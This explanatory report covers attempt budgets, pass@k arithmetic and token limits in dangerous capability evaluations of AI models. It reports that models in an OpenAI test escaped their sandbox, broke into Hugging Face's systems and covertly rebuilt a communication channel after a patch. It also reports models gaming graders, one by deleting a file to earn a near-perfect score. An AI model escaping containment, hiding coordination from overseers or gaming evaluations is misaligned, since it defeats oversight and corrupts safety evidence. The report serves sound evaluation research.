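# Attempt budgets and first-try success in dangerous capability evaluations

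## What counts as an attempt, a success and a warning

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI companies, government institutes and specialist firms run these tests, mostly before a company releases a new model, and use the results to decide what safeguards the model needs. Alignment evaluations separately test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, explains the distinction by noting that a model can be dangerous while obeying every instruction if the person instructing it means harm.

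Much of the testing concerns cybersecurity, and capture-the-flag exercises are a common format. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, trace the format to public hacking competitions. The organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a computer system, and whoever finds and submits it has solved the exercise.

A score on such exercises means little until somebody compares it with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while one at the Critical level creates a new kind of route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm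 as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

For each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which the model may have reached the capability being tested. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the scores and can order deeper studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts, before it advises the company's leadership. If no score reaches its threshold, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. How the testers obtained a low score matters because that score can end the inquiry.

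OpenAI's model Astra went through this process in 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it tightened security and paused some internal work before it was sure. By September 1, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), it had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on an exploit-writing benchmark. In expert-led assessments, it had also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack. Other cases have been less clear. Anthropic, a rival developer with its own thresholds, called pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some of its models had clearly approached a threshold, but the available tests could not show whether they had passed it.

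### Why a failure shows less than a success

A success, such as a working browser attack, sets a lower bound on what a model can do. Even a hundred failures set no upper bound, because a different prompt, a better tool or some further training might have turned one of them into a success. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make this argument in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. One of their examples is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of one type in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Researchers on the Naptime project then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% of the flaws with one attempt at each and all of them with several.

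Elicitation means using prompts, tools or training to bring out what a model can do. OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation in its own tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the model's abilities.

Some failures have mundane causes, such as a broken task, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives as the usual explanation when a strong model scores zero over a hundred runs. Others occur because the model stops too soon or reaches the limit on how much text it can process. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Model E typically worked until it hit that limit, whereas Model F stopped long before. Raising the limit in simulations hardly changed Model E's success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, so a failure sometimes does reflect inability. Results at several limits give a much better idea of why a model failed than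 a single score at one limit, which cannot distinguish these causes.

Successes need checking as well. Barnett and Thiergart write that a completed task "conclusively establishes" the capability, which is too strong unless someone has checked how the model completed it. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that produced the correct flag from its training data without opening the file that contained it. In another case, a model that had to reproduce the contents of a file deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and received a nearly perfect score.

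### Attempts, submissions and actions

Suppose a model is given a capture-the-flag exercise on a Linux machine. Its first forty commands fail because of wrong passwords, a script that crashes and an unresponsive port. The forty-first command opens the file containing the flag, and the model submits the correct flag.

An attempt, or run, is one independent try at a task, with the machine reset and no memory of earlier tries. A submission is an answer the model hands in during an attempt. An action is a single step inside an attempt, such as a command. In the example, the model made one attempt and one submission, and forty of its actions failed. The scoreboard shows a success at the first attempt, and the forty failures appear only in the transcript, which is the complete record of the run.

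Now suppose the model had first submitted a wrong string, learned that it was wrong, and kept working until it found the flag. It would still have succeeded in its first attempt, but with its second submission. Whether the evaluator records a success then depends on the attempt budget, which is the number of attempts or submissions the rules allow before the task counts as failed.

Published sources use these words in conflicting ways. Anthropic calls an attempt a "trial". *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), calls it a "trajectory". UK AISI also maintains Inspect, a widely used software package for running evaluations. In *ReAct Agent*, a page of Inspect's documentation, "attempts" means submissions within one run, with one allowed by default. In their main experiment,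 McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times under each set of rules and allowed up to 999 submissions per run, so "five attempts" could describe a test that allows almost five thousand answers.

### Three meanings of "first try"

People who write that a model succeeded "at the first try" may mean that it succeeded in its first run, that its first answer was right, or that it succeeded on first contact with the real target, without having practiced on that target.

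The model in the example achieved both a first-run and a first-answer success. If the machine had belonged to a real company, each of the forty bad commands would have given the company's defenders a chance to notice the attack. A model can therefore score well per run and still be easy to notice. An attacker might also let a model fail a hundred times against a private copy of the target's software, keep the one method that worked, and use it once against the real system. The defenders would then see nothing before the break-in, even though the model has a poor score per run.

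Evaluators can measure first runs and first answers directly. First contact is much harder to test, partly because, as CSIS points out, safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises. A model may also have practised on a test without the evaluators noticing, because its training data already contained the test. OpenAI worried about this with Astra's perfect score and built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. That is closer to first contact than an old benchmark, though it still tests known flaws in an environment the evaluators chose.

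### Success rates and budgets

Three measures describe how often a model succeeds. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k of them do. Anthropic describes pass@1 as success on the "first try". The phrase is natural but slightly misleading, because every run starts fresh and the first is no different from the rest. Evaluators usually estimate pass@1 by running a task many times and averaging the results.

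The relevant measure depends on the harm. An attacker who can retry unseen needs one success in k attempts. One who gets a single chance before the defenders react depends on pass@1, and one who must hit ten similar targets on the same night depends on pass^k. Thresholds seldom specify the measure. One exception is a worked example by Gekker and colleagues, in which the threshold is code that spreads through a network and does damage 10% of the time. Because that threshold is a rate, a single run can't show whether a model has reached it.

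Evaluators often limit tokens as well as attempts. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and a token budget caps how many a model may use in one attempt. Token use is the usual measure of the computing power a model spends during a test. By default, Inspect counts every token the model reads or writes, but evaluators can choose to count only those it writes, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, another page of the Inspect documentation. A model working through a long task rereads much of its own history at each step, so a budget of 500,000 tokens that is generous when only written tokens count can be tight when all tokens count.

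The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A language model can only produce text on its own, so the scaffold runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. A score for an "agent" is therefore a score for the model and scaffold together. Hardware and time limits also affect the score. Engineers at Anthropic write that two agents with different resources and time limits "aren't taking the same test".

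Correctness feedback means telling the model whether its submission was right. McFadyen and colleagues tested models with and without it. Without feedback, the model received only the message "Your answer has been saved" and had to judge for itself whether to go on. With feedback, it could keep searching until its answer was correct. Which rule is more realistic depends on the danger. Someone who tries a stolen password finds out at once whether it works, while someone following a laboratory protocol may learn only at the end that an early step went wrong. Real systems can also restrict guessing, for instance by locking an account after a few wrong passwords. Gekker and colleagues suggest that evaluators limit the number of answers when they want to imitate such constraints.

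### Kinds of warning

These choices bear on two questions. The first is how much the attempt budget changes a verdict of danger. A model that stays below a threshold with one run per task might have crossed it with ten runs, or with ten times the tokens. The second is whether overseers lose the warning signals they rely on when models succeed at the first try at tasks where people need many failures. A warning signal is an observable event that alerts overseers to a danger before the harm occurs. OpenAI limits its main list of dangers to harms that people would feel immediately or could not undo, and the first successful attack that causes such harm comes too late to serve as a warning.

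A failed attempt in the world serves as a warning only if somebody notices it and responds. For example, a clumsy intrusion may set off an alarm, or a would-be poisoner may make a mistake that alerts the police. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks earlier, after being given tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI discovered the coordination when it caused an outage, patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used during the break-in.

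Evaluators can deliberately design tests so that partial success is a useful signal. In a cyber range, a simulated computer network, a model must carry out a whole attack from entry to final objective. UK AISI divides one of its ranges, The Last Ones, into 32 milestones. If a model gets through only 20, it has failed to complete the attack, but the evaluators know roughly how far it has to go. Pass-or-fail scoring loses that information. Gekker and colleagues note that a model that gets 90% of a procedure right but makes a mistake at the last step scores zero. The token budget also matters, because a model that runs out of tokens at the twentieth milestone gets the same score as one that is stuck there.

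Overseers also look for slow improvement between model generations. They hope that lesser "precursor" abilities will appear before the dangerous one, leaving time to prepare safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can count on this. The dangerous ability may emerge after the precursor but before the next evaluation, or both may appear together.

A small attempt budget can hide slow improvement. Suppose one model solves a dangerous task in one run out of five and its successor solves it every time. Evaluators who run the task once on each model will most likely record a failure for the older model and a success for the newer one, so the change will look like a sudden jump. With more runs, they would probably have seen the older model succeed sometimes, a generation before its successor did so reliably.

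## The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a task in one attempt out of ten, on average. Someone who makes ten attempts isn't certain to succeed, but the odds are better than even. Each attempt fails with probability 0.9, so ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.9^10, which is about 35%. At least one succeeds the other 65% of the time. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, then

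pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula holds only if p stays the same across attempts, as it does when every run starts fresh. Real attackers may learn from their failures, which raises p, or defenders may patch the weakness, which can reduce p to zero.

### Estimating pass@k from a set of runs

Evaluators never observe p itself, so they have to estimate it. If a model succeeds in 3 of 30 attempts at a task, the estimated pass@1 is 10%, and putting 0.1 into the formula gives a pass@10 of 65%. This method underestimates pass@10 on average. The formula's curve flattens as p rises, so an estimate of p that is slightly too low lowers the result by more than an equally large overestimate raises it.

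A better method is to imagine drawing ten of the 30 runs at random and to ask how often the draw would include at least one success. Write n for the number of runs, c for the number of successes and C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. Then

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of possible draws that contain only failures. With 3 successes in 30 runs it is 28%, so the estimate of pass@10 is 72%. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its errors cancel out over many repetitions, but a single estimate can still be far off. The estimate would have been 56% with two successes and 82% with four. The estimator requires at least k runs, so 30 runs cannot directly give a pass@100.

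Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the estimator to measure Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They drew 200 samples for each of 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100.

Automated tests picked out the samples that worked, which Chen and colleagues compare to having an oracle choose the best of the k samples. A fine-tuned version of Codex produced at least one correct program within 100 samples for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers instead chose the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability, without running the tests, they solved only 44.5%. Pass@k therefore describes an attacker who gets feedback on correctness, and it overstates the chances of one who has to guess which attempt worked.

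The best temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also depends on k. For one of the smaller Codex models, it was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for 100, because more varied samples make it more likely that at least one works. Evaluators who tune a model for pass@1 and then calculate pass@100 from the same runs will probably understate what an attacker could achieve with many attempts.

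*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against the cruder mistake of counting the test cases that a single program passes as separate attempts, since a program checked against thirty test cases is still one attempt.

### When some tasks are much harder than others

Most evaluations report an average over many tasks, and the formula does not work on averages. Suppose every task in a test has a 10% chance of success per attempt. Mean pass@1 is 10% and mean pass@10 is 65%. If instead the model solves half the tasks 20% of the time and can never solve the other half, mean pass@1 is still 10%, but mean pass@10 is only about 45% and cannot exceed 50% with any number of attempts.

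Codex shows the same effect. It left almost a third of the problems unsolved after 100 samples each. If every problem had had a 28.8% chance of being solved per sample, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them. Chen and colleagues give three example problems that Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. A hundred samples make success nearly certain on the first two, but give only a 39% chance on the third.

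Current models differ a lot in how they spread their successes. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 simulated office tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims. The tasks are harmless, but few public datasets include so many repeated runs of recent models. Here are the results for four of them, including pass^20, the chance that all 20 attempts succeed:

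| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks never solved | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 106 | 241 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 147 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 31 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | 54 | 38 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same pass@1 score, so an evaluation that ran each task once would not distinguish them. But on 378 of the 507 tasks, Astra either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt, while Kimi-K3 was that consistent on only 99. A user who could try each task 20 times and needed only one success would complete more of them with Kimi-K3, while someone who needed the same task done correctly 20 times in a row would succeed much more often with Astra.

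Evaluators with a limited budget have to choose between more runs and more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat the tasks in a test as a random sample from some wider population. The variance of the average success rate is then

(τ² + v / N) / M

where M is the number of tasks and N the number of runs per task. τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and v is the average of p(1 − p), which measures the luck in a single run. Take 20 tasks from the uneven population above, where half the tasks have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0. With one run per task, the standard error of the 10% average is 6.7 percentage points. Ten runs per task reduce it to 3.0 points, but even infinitely many would leave 2.2. The remaining error comes from having only 20 tasks, and only more tasks can reduce it. If the evaluators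 care solely about those particular 20 tasks, this part of the error disappears and more runs are enough. Milletarì and Kundu add that extra attempts can't correct a set of tasks that was unrepresentative to begin with.

### What it means when every run fails

A model that fails a task in all ten runs may still have a substantial success rate. If its success rate were p, it would fail ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)^10. Setting this to 0.05 gives p of about 26%, so evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 26%. With no success in 100 runs, the limit drops to about 3%. When there are more than a few dozen runs and none succeeds, three divided by the number of runs is a good approximation of the limit.

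If a model succeeds on 26% of attempts, someone who makes ten attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten failed runs are therefore very weak evidence of safety against an attacker who will try ten times, and the same is true of 100 failed runs against an attacker who will try 100 times. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, evaluators need about 58 runs, all of them failures, for each attempt the attacker will make. For ten attempts, that is more than 580 runs of a single task. The result would still apply only to the prompts, tools and token budget that the evaluators used.

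Larger samples lower the limit but never bring it to zero. In a public dataset by Brown and colleagues (2024), the model Llama-3-70B failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of 140 programming-contest problems. These results cannot establish whether those 87 problems are impossible for the model or each have a tiny chance of success. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, calculated that 71.3% of the problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts each under the first assumption and 67.8% under the second.

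### Succeeding every time and at every step

For a single task, pass^k is p^k. A model that succeeds nine times out of ten has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats pass@k as an optimistic bound on a model's capabilities and pass^k as a pessimistic one.

The unbiased estimator of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), so a task scores zero on pass^20 unless all 20 runs succeeded. Li and colleagues instead raised each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, which gives a task with 19 successes a score of 36%. Their method puts Kimi-K3's pass^20 at 17.6%, while the unbiased estimator would put it at 13.4%.

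The same multiplication applies to a chain of steps that must all succeed, such as the 32 milestones of The Last Ones. A model with a 95% chance of success at each step completes all 32 about 19% of the time. Raising the chance per step to 99% increases that to about 72%. Small gains in per-step reliability can therefore make a long attack feasible quite suddenly.

This calculation assumes that one mistake ends the attack and that the steps succeed or fail independently, but both assumptions are often wrong. If the 95% model can try each step twice, its chance of success at each step rises to 99.75% and its chance of finishing to 92%. Steps may also depend on the same piece of knowledge. A model that succeeds at each of two steps 10% of the time would complete both 1% of the time if they were independent, but it may complete both up to 10% of the time if they depend on whether it has understood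 the target's software.

Evaluators sometimes use such chains to study tasks that models almost never complete. Following a method by Phuong and colleagues (2024), they start the model from a prepared position at each milestone and run it there several times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what evaluators can conclude if all these runs fail. The answer depends on whether an attacker keeps their progress after a failure. In one example, the model has failed ten times at each of four milestones, and the evaluators want to be 97.5% confident that an attacker's chance of completing the task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the evaluators can have that confidence for an attacker who makes up to 169 tries, counting each try at a milestone separately. The limit falls to ten tries if the attacker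 keeps the progress already made.

The gap is so large because a model that keeps its progress doesn't need consecutive successes. Suppose a model passes each of four milestones 10% of the time and has 20 tries in total. It will finish about 13% of the time if it keeps its progress and less than 0.2% of the time if each failure sends it back to the start. Many real intrusions resemble the case with saved progress, since a stolen password often still works the next day. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also have to assume that the model does no better at a milestone during a real attack than it did from the prepared position. Their method doesn't test that assumption.

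### Predicting many attempts from a few

An evaluator limited to 30 runs per task may need to estimate the chance of at least one success when users make 10,000 attempts. The unbiased estimator doesn't work for more attempts than the evaluator ran, so researchers fit a curve to the results and extrapolate.

A common choice is a power law, in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate is proportional to a fixed negative power of k. On any single task, however, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with k, which is much faster. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues trace the slower decline in the average to a small number of extremely hard tasks. The easy tasks are soon solved, and the remaining failures come almost entirely from the few tasks where p is close to zero.

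*Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fitting power laws directly worked badly. The estimates for different values of k come from the same runs, so they are not independent, as ordinary regression requires. The power law may also hold only for values of k larger than the number of attempts sampled, and some of the fitted curves predicted success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues instead model how difficulty varies between tasks, assuming that each task's success rate p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They choose the curve that best fits the observed number of successes on each task, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over it.

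Their second improvement is to give each new run to the task with the fewest successes so far, because runs on harder tasks are more informative. At k = 1,000, it hardly matters whether an easy task has a 25% or a 75% chance of success per attempt, since at least one attempt will almost certainly succeed. The researchers tested the method on mathematics problems, programming contests and harmful requests that models are supposed to refuse, using datasets with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. With at most 10,000 runs across all the problems in a dataset, their forecasts were more accurate than those of the older methods.

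Such forecasts depend on the assumed curve, and adding tasks does not remove that dependence. In the test with the mean pass@1 of 10%, an evaluator who runs each task once sees successes on about 10% of tasks, whether every task has p = 0.1 or half have p = 0.2 and the rest p = 0. Even with a million tasks, the evaluator could not distinguish these cases without a second run on each task. The model would then solve about 1% of tasks twice in the first case and 2% in the second. Singh and Singh prove that, in general, evaluators can use pooled counts from n runs per task to determine pass@k up to k = n, but for larger k the same counts nearly always fit a range of values.

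In four cases from the Brown dataset, assuming 16 runs per task and a target of 1,000 attempts, the highest share of unsolved tasks that fitted the data was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. The largest ratio matters least for judging danger. It comes from a set of mathematics problems on which Llama-3-70B's pass@1,000 could be anywhere from 92.5% to nearly 100%, and the model is very capable in either case. The ratio of 1.5 comes from the programming contests, where pass@1,000 could be anywhere from 22.5% to 49.7%, and a capability threshold could easily fall within that range.

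The tasks most likely to cause trouble have a p too small to show up in the test but large enough for an attacker to succeed over many attempts. A task with p = 0.5% has only an 8% chance of producing a success in 16 runs, while someone who makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly solve it. More runs per task help, and with 64 the range for the mathematics problems shrank to about 3%. The beta curve can also have the wrong shape. In a set of school mathematics problems, one task had a success rate of 0.13% and all the others were above 20%. A smooth curve cannot fit a single task so much harder than the rest, and the beta forecast understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. This error overstated the model's ability, so in a safety evaluation it would have been on the cautious side.

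*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses a slightly different problem, in which millions of people ask a model different things and a few requests may be much more likely than the rest to draw out a dangerous answer. If request i has probability p_i of doing so, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is one minus the product of all the (1 − p_i). The requests with the largest p_i account for most of the risk, and a small test may include none of them.

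Their method measures p for every request in a test set, keeps the ten highest values, and transforms each one to −log(−log p). Plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests, these values should lie roughly on a straight line. Extending the line gives the highest p to expect among, say, 100 times as many requests. Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide for a release decision, but the forecasts are much better than concluding from 900 harmless answers that the risk is zero.

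The line is fitted to ten points, so an unlucky test set can change its slope. The researchers also drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when they see what the model refuses. Neither this method nor the beta curve can predict a new technique that raises p.

### What a success costs

A model that succeeds in only 1% of attempts can still succeed at low cost if each attempt is inexpensive. At a dollar per run, a success costs $100 on average. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, made this argument in December 2025 in *When Success Rates Mislead*. The paper proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) had already defined the same quantity for language models in general, as the cost of one attempt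 divided by its chance of success.

Irregular gives two examples from its own tests of a leading model. In the first, the model had to exploit a misused encryption scheme. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, so the expected cost per success was $224. In the second, the model had to move through a network and exploit a recently disclosed flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, so the expected cost per success was $965. The second task looks easier by success rate, but it costs about four times as much to solve. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat both as "practically solved".

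An attacker who budgets only the expected cost may still fail. In the encryption example, the expected cost of $224 pays for about 59 runs, which give a 64% chance of success. A 95% chance requires about 175 runs, which cost up to $667.

The cost per success is also only as precise as the success rate used to calculate it. One success in 24 runs, for example, would give a rate of about 4.16%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 21%. At $40.18 per run, the cost per success could then be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000, so a published cost should be accompanied by the number of runs.

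The limit on each run also affects the cost. Successful runs on the network task cost $7.15 on average, because the model stopped when it reached the goal, while failed runs continued until they hit the limit. A very low limit cuts off runs that would have succeeded, and a very high one wastes money on runs that would fail anyway. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* therefore recommends calculating the cost at several limits to find where it is lowest.

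When no run succeeds, the formula divides by zero and gives an infinite cost, which overstates what the evaluators know. The true success rate could be as high as about three divided by the number of runs, so they can say with 95% confidence only that a success costs at least about a third of what they have spent. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one abandoned after $2. By this rule, a success costs at least about $3,300 on the first task and 67 cents on the second.

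Prices also change, so Irregular suggests reporting token counts along with dollars. It notes that a $500 success might cost $50 a year later. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.5 solved more multi-stage attack scenarios than GPT-5.4 at a lower cost per success, but its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost was similar to or slightly higher than GPT-5.5's.

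### Which measure fits which attacker

One hypothetical model breaks into a certain kind of server 5% of the time at $1 per attempt, and another does so 60% of the time at $50 per attempt. A criminal who scans the internet for thousands of such servers, and suffers nothing when an attempt fails, should prefer the first model, which costs $20 per success on average, compared with $83 for the second. A spy who needs one particular server, and whose operation ends if the first attempt sets off an alarm, should choose the second.

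For the criminal, the useful measures are the expected cost per success and pass@k, with k set by the budget. According to Irregular, retrying is easier when the attacker has many targets, a failed attack leaves the way in open, few failures have consequences, and defenders struggle to distinguish real attacks from noise. Irregular considers AI especially worrying because it may let people who previously lacked the skill carry out large numbers of complex attacks.

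Pass@1 matters most for the spy. A failed attempt on a sensitive live system can alert the defenders, permanently close the way in or cause a diplomatic incident, and a low price per attempt doesn't make up for that. For an attacker who could survive two failures but not three, the relevant measure is pass@3, which is 14% for the first model and 94% for the second. How many failures an attacker can survive depends on how likely defenders are to notice each one, which a test without defenders cannot measure.

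Published averages often don't make clear which of these attackers the reader should consider. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% across ten long attack scenarios, with at least one success on nine of them. The 59% is closer to what the spy could expect from a single attempt at a scenario, and the nine out of ten is closer to what the criminal could achieve with several. Evaluators who choose k after seeing the results can pick the more alarming or the more reassuring number. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of the field by Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), recommends fixing the attempt budget in advance.

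## Experiments that vary the compute and the number of tries

The formulas for repeated attempts take the success rate p as given, but p depends on the rules of the test. A model's p changes if it may use ten million tokens instead of one million, or if it learns that its first answer was wrong. In their June 2026 study, McFadyen and colleagues measured these effects by running the same models in the same simple scaffold under different rules.

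The main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Each model worked on five benchmarks. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro requires changes to real software, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems. HealthBench tests medical advice, which a second model grades against doctors' criteria, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert questions from many academic fields. None of these directly measures a dangerous ability, so the researchers added existing UK AISI data on ten models attempting 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five models attempting the cyber range The Last Ones. The study covered twelve models in total.

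In the main experiment, each model ran each task ten times, five with correctness feedback and five without. When a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary the model wrote, so a run could use far more text than the model can process at once. A run ended when the model used up its tokens or, in the feedback condition, gave a correct answer. It also ended if a grading model judged that at least three submissions in a row were the same answer in different words.

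### Longer attempts

The researchers compared success at the budgets common in published tests with success at their own, higher limits. Where published budgets varied, they started from the largest.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Published budget (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
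| TerminalBench | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the one on FrontierMath is based on only twelve problems. The gains on the software benchmarks are small partly because the starting budget was already large. For TerminalBench, 7.3 million tokens corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, but the median limit in the published benchmark is 15 minutes. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a related post from July 2026, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator who uses one of the stricter published limits could therefore underestimate a model's capability by much more than the table suggests.

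Hacking tasks are closer to the dangers that thresholds describe. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues set a low bar, however, counting a model as still improving if it gained at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On whole simulated networks, UK AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens.

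UK AISI and Irregular had first reported the effect in March 2026. Each tested models on some of its private hacking tasks with 10 to 50 times the usual budget. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result. Models first solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the extra budget than earlier models did. Both organisations caution that they made too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and that they could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

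Individual long runs are cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, a run cost UK AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to $20 for most hard ones, and a few tasks came close to $100. At UK AISI's average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Strong evidence that a model would fail a given task even if an attacker had ten attempts requires about 580 failed runs, which would cost about $5,800. Gathering that evidence for all 71 tasks would cost over $400,000. UK AISI has since released optstop, a tool described as continuing evaluations where uncertainty is high and stopping them where the estimates are good enough.

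Spending limits can also change which model looks most capable. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of real-world security work from start to finish, varied the limit between $1 and $10 per task. Claude Opus 4.5, which costs more per token than its competitors, did poorly at the low limits but could achieve the best results when the limit was high enough.

### When more tokens add little

HealthBench is the clearest case of wasted compute, since its score hardly moved when the budget rose more than 600-fold. UK AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. A model that has written medical advice has nothing to test it against. McFadyen and colleagues leave open whether a different scaffold or a better grader would have revealed gains.

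Agents that can run code don't always benefit from extra tokens. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), AI agents tried to improve other models and were judged by those models' scores on standard tests. Extra tokens clearly improved scores on easy mathematics and programming tests. On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, about 14 million additional tokens led to only one more correct answer, which was within the noise. The agents had spent the tokens refining their initial strategy, but the harder test required a different one.

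*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* found that raising the token limit also hardly helped Model E on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, even though the model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed. The date probably matters, because UK AISI described that exercise in July 2025 and the models predate those that made good use of long runs in its study with Irregular. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench did rise with the budget, but unevenly across tasks. On a defensive exercise, in which agents investigate an intrusion from the records it left, a larger budget made almost no difference. The best agent on that exercise, Claude Opus 4.8, used about a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek models.

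MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance levelled off past some number of tokens in every period of model releases it examined. It also estimates that matching a model's performance with 10 times less training compute requires about 25 times more compute at test time. Evaluators still can't safely rely on low budgets, because the point at which performance levels off differs between models and tasks, and they can find it only by testing beyond it.

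### More answers within one attempt

McFadyen and colleagues found that allowing several submissions per run improved results on all five main benchmarks. The share of successful runs rose most on HLE, where it was 17.3 percentage points higher after all submissions than after the first. The rise was a little over 14 points on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath. These figures are averages over the conditions with and without feedback.

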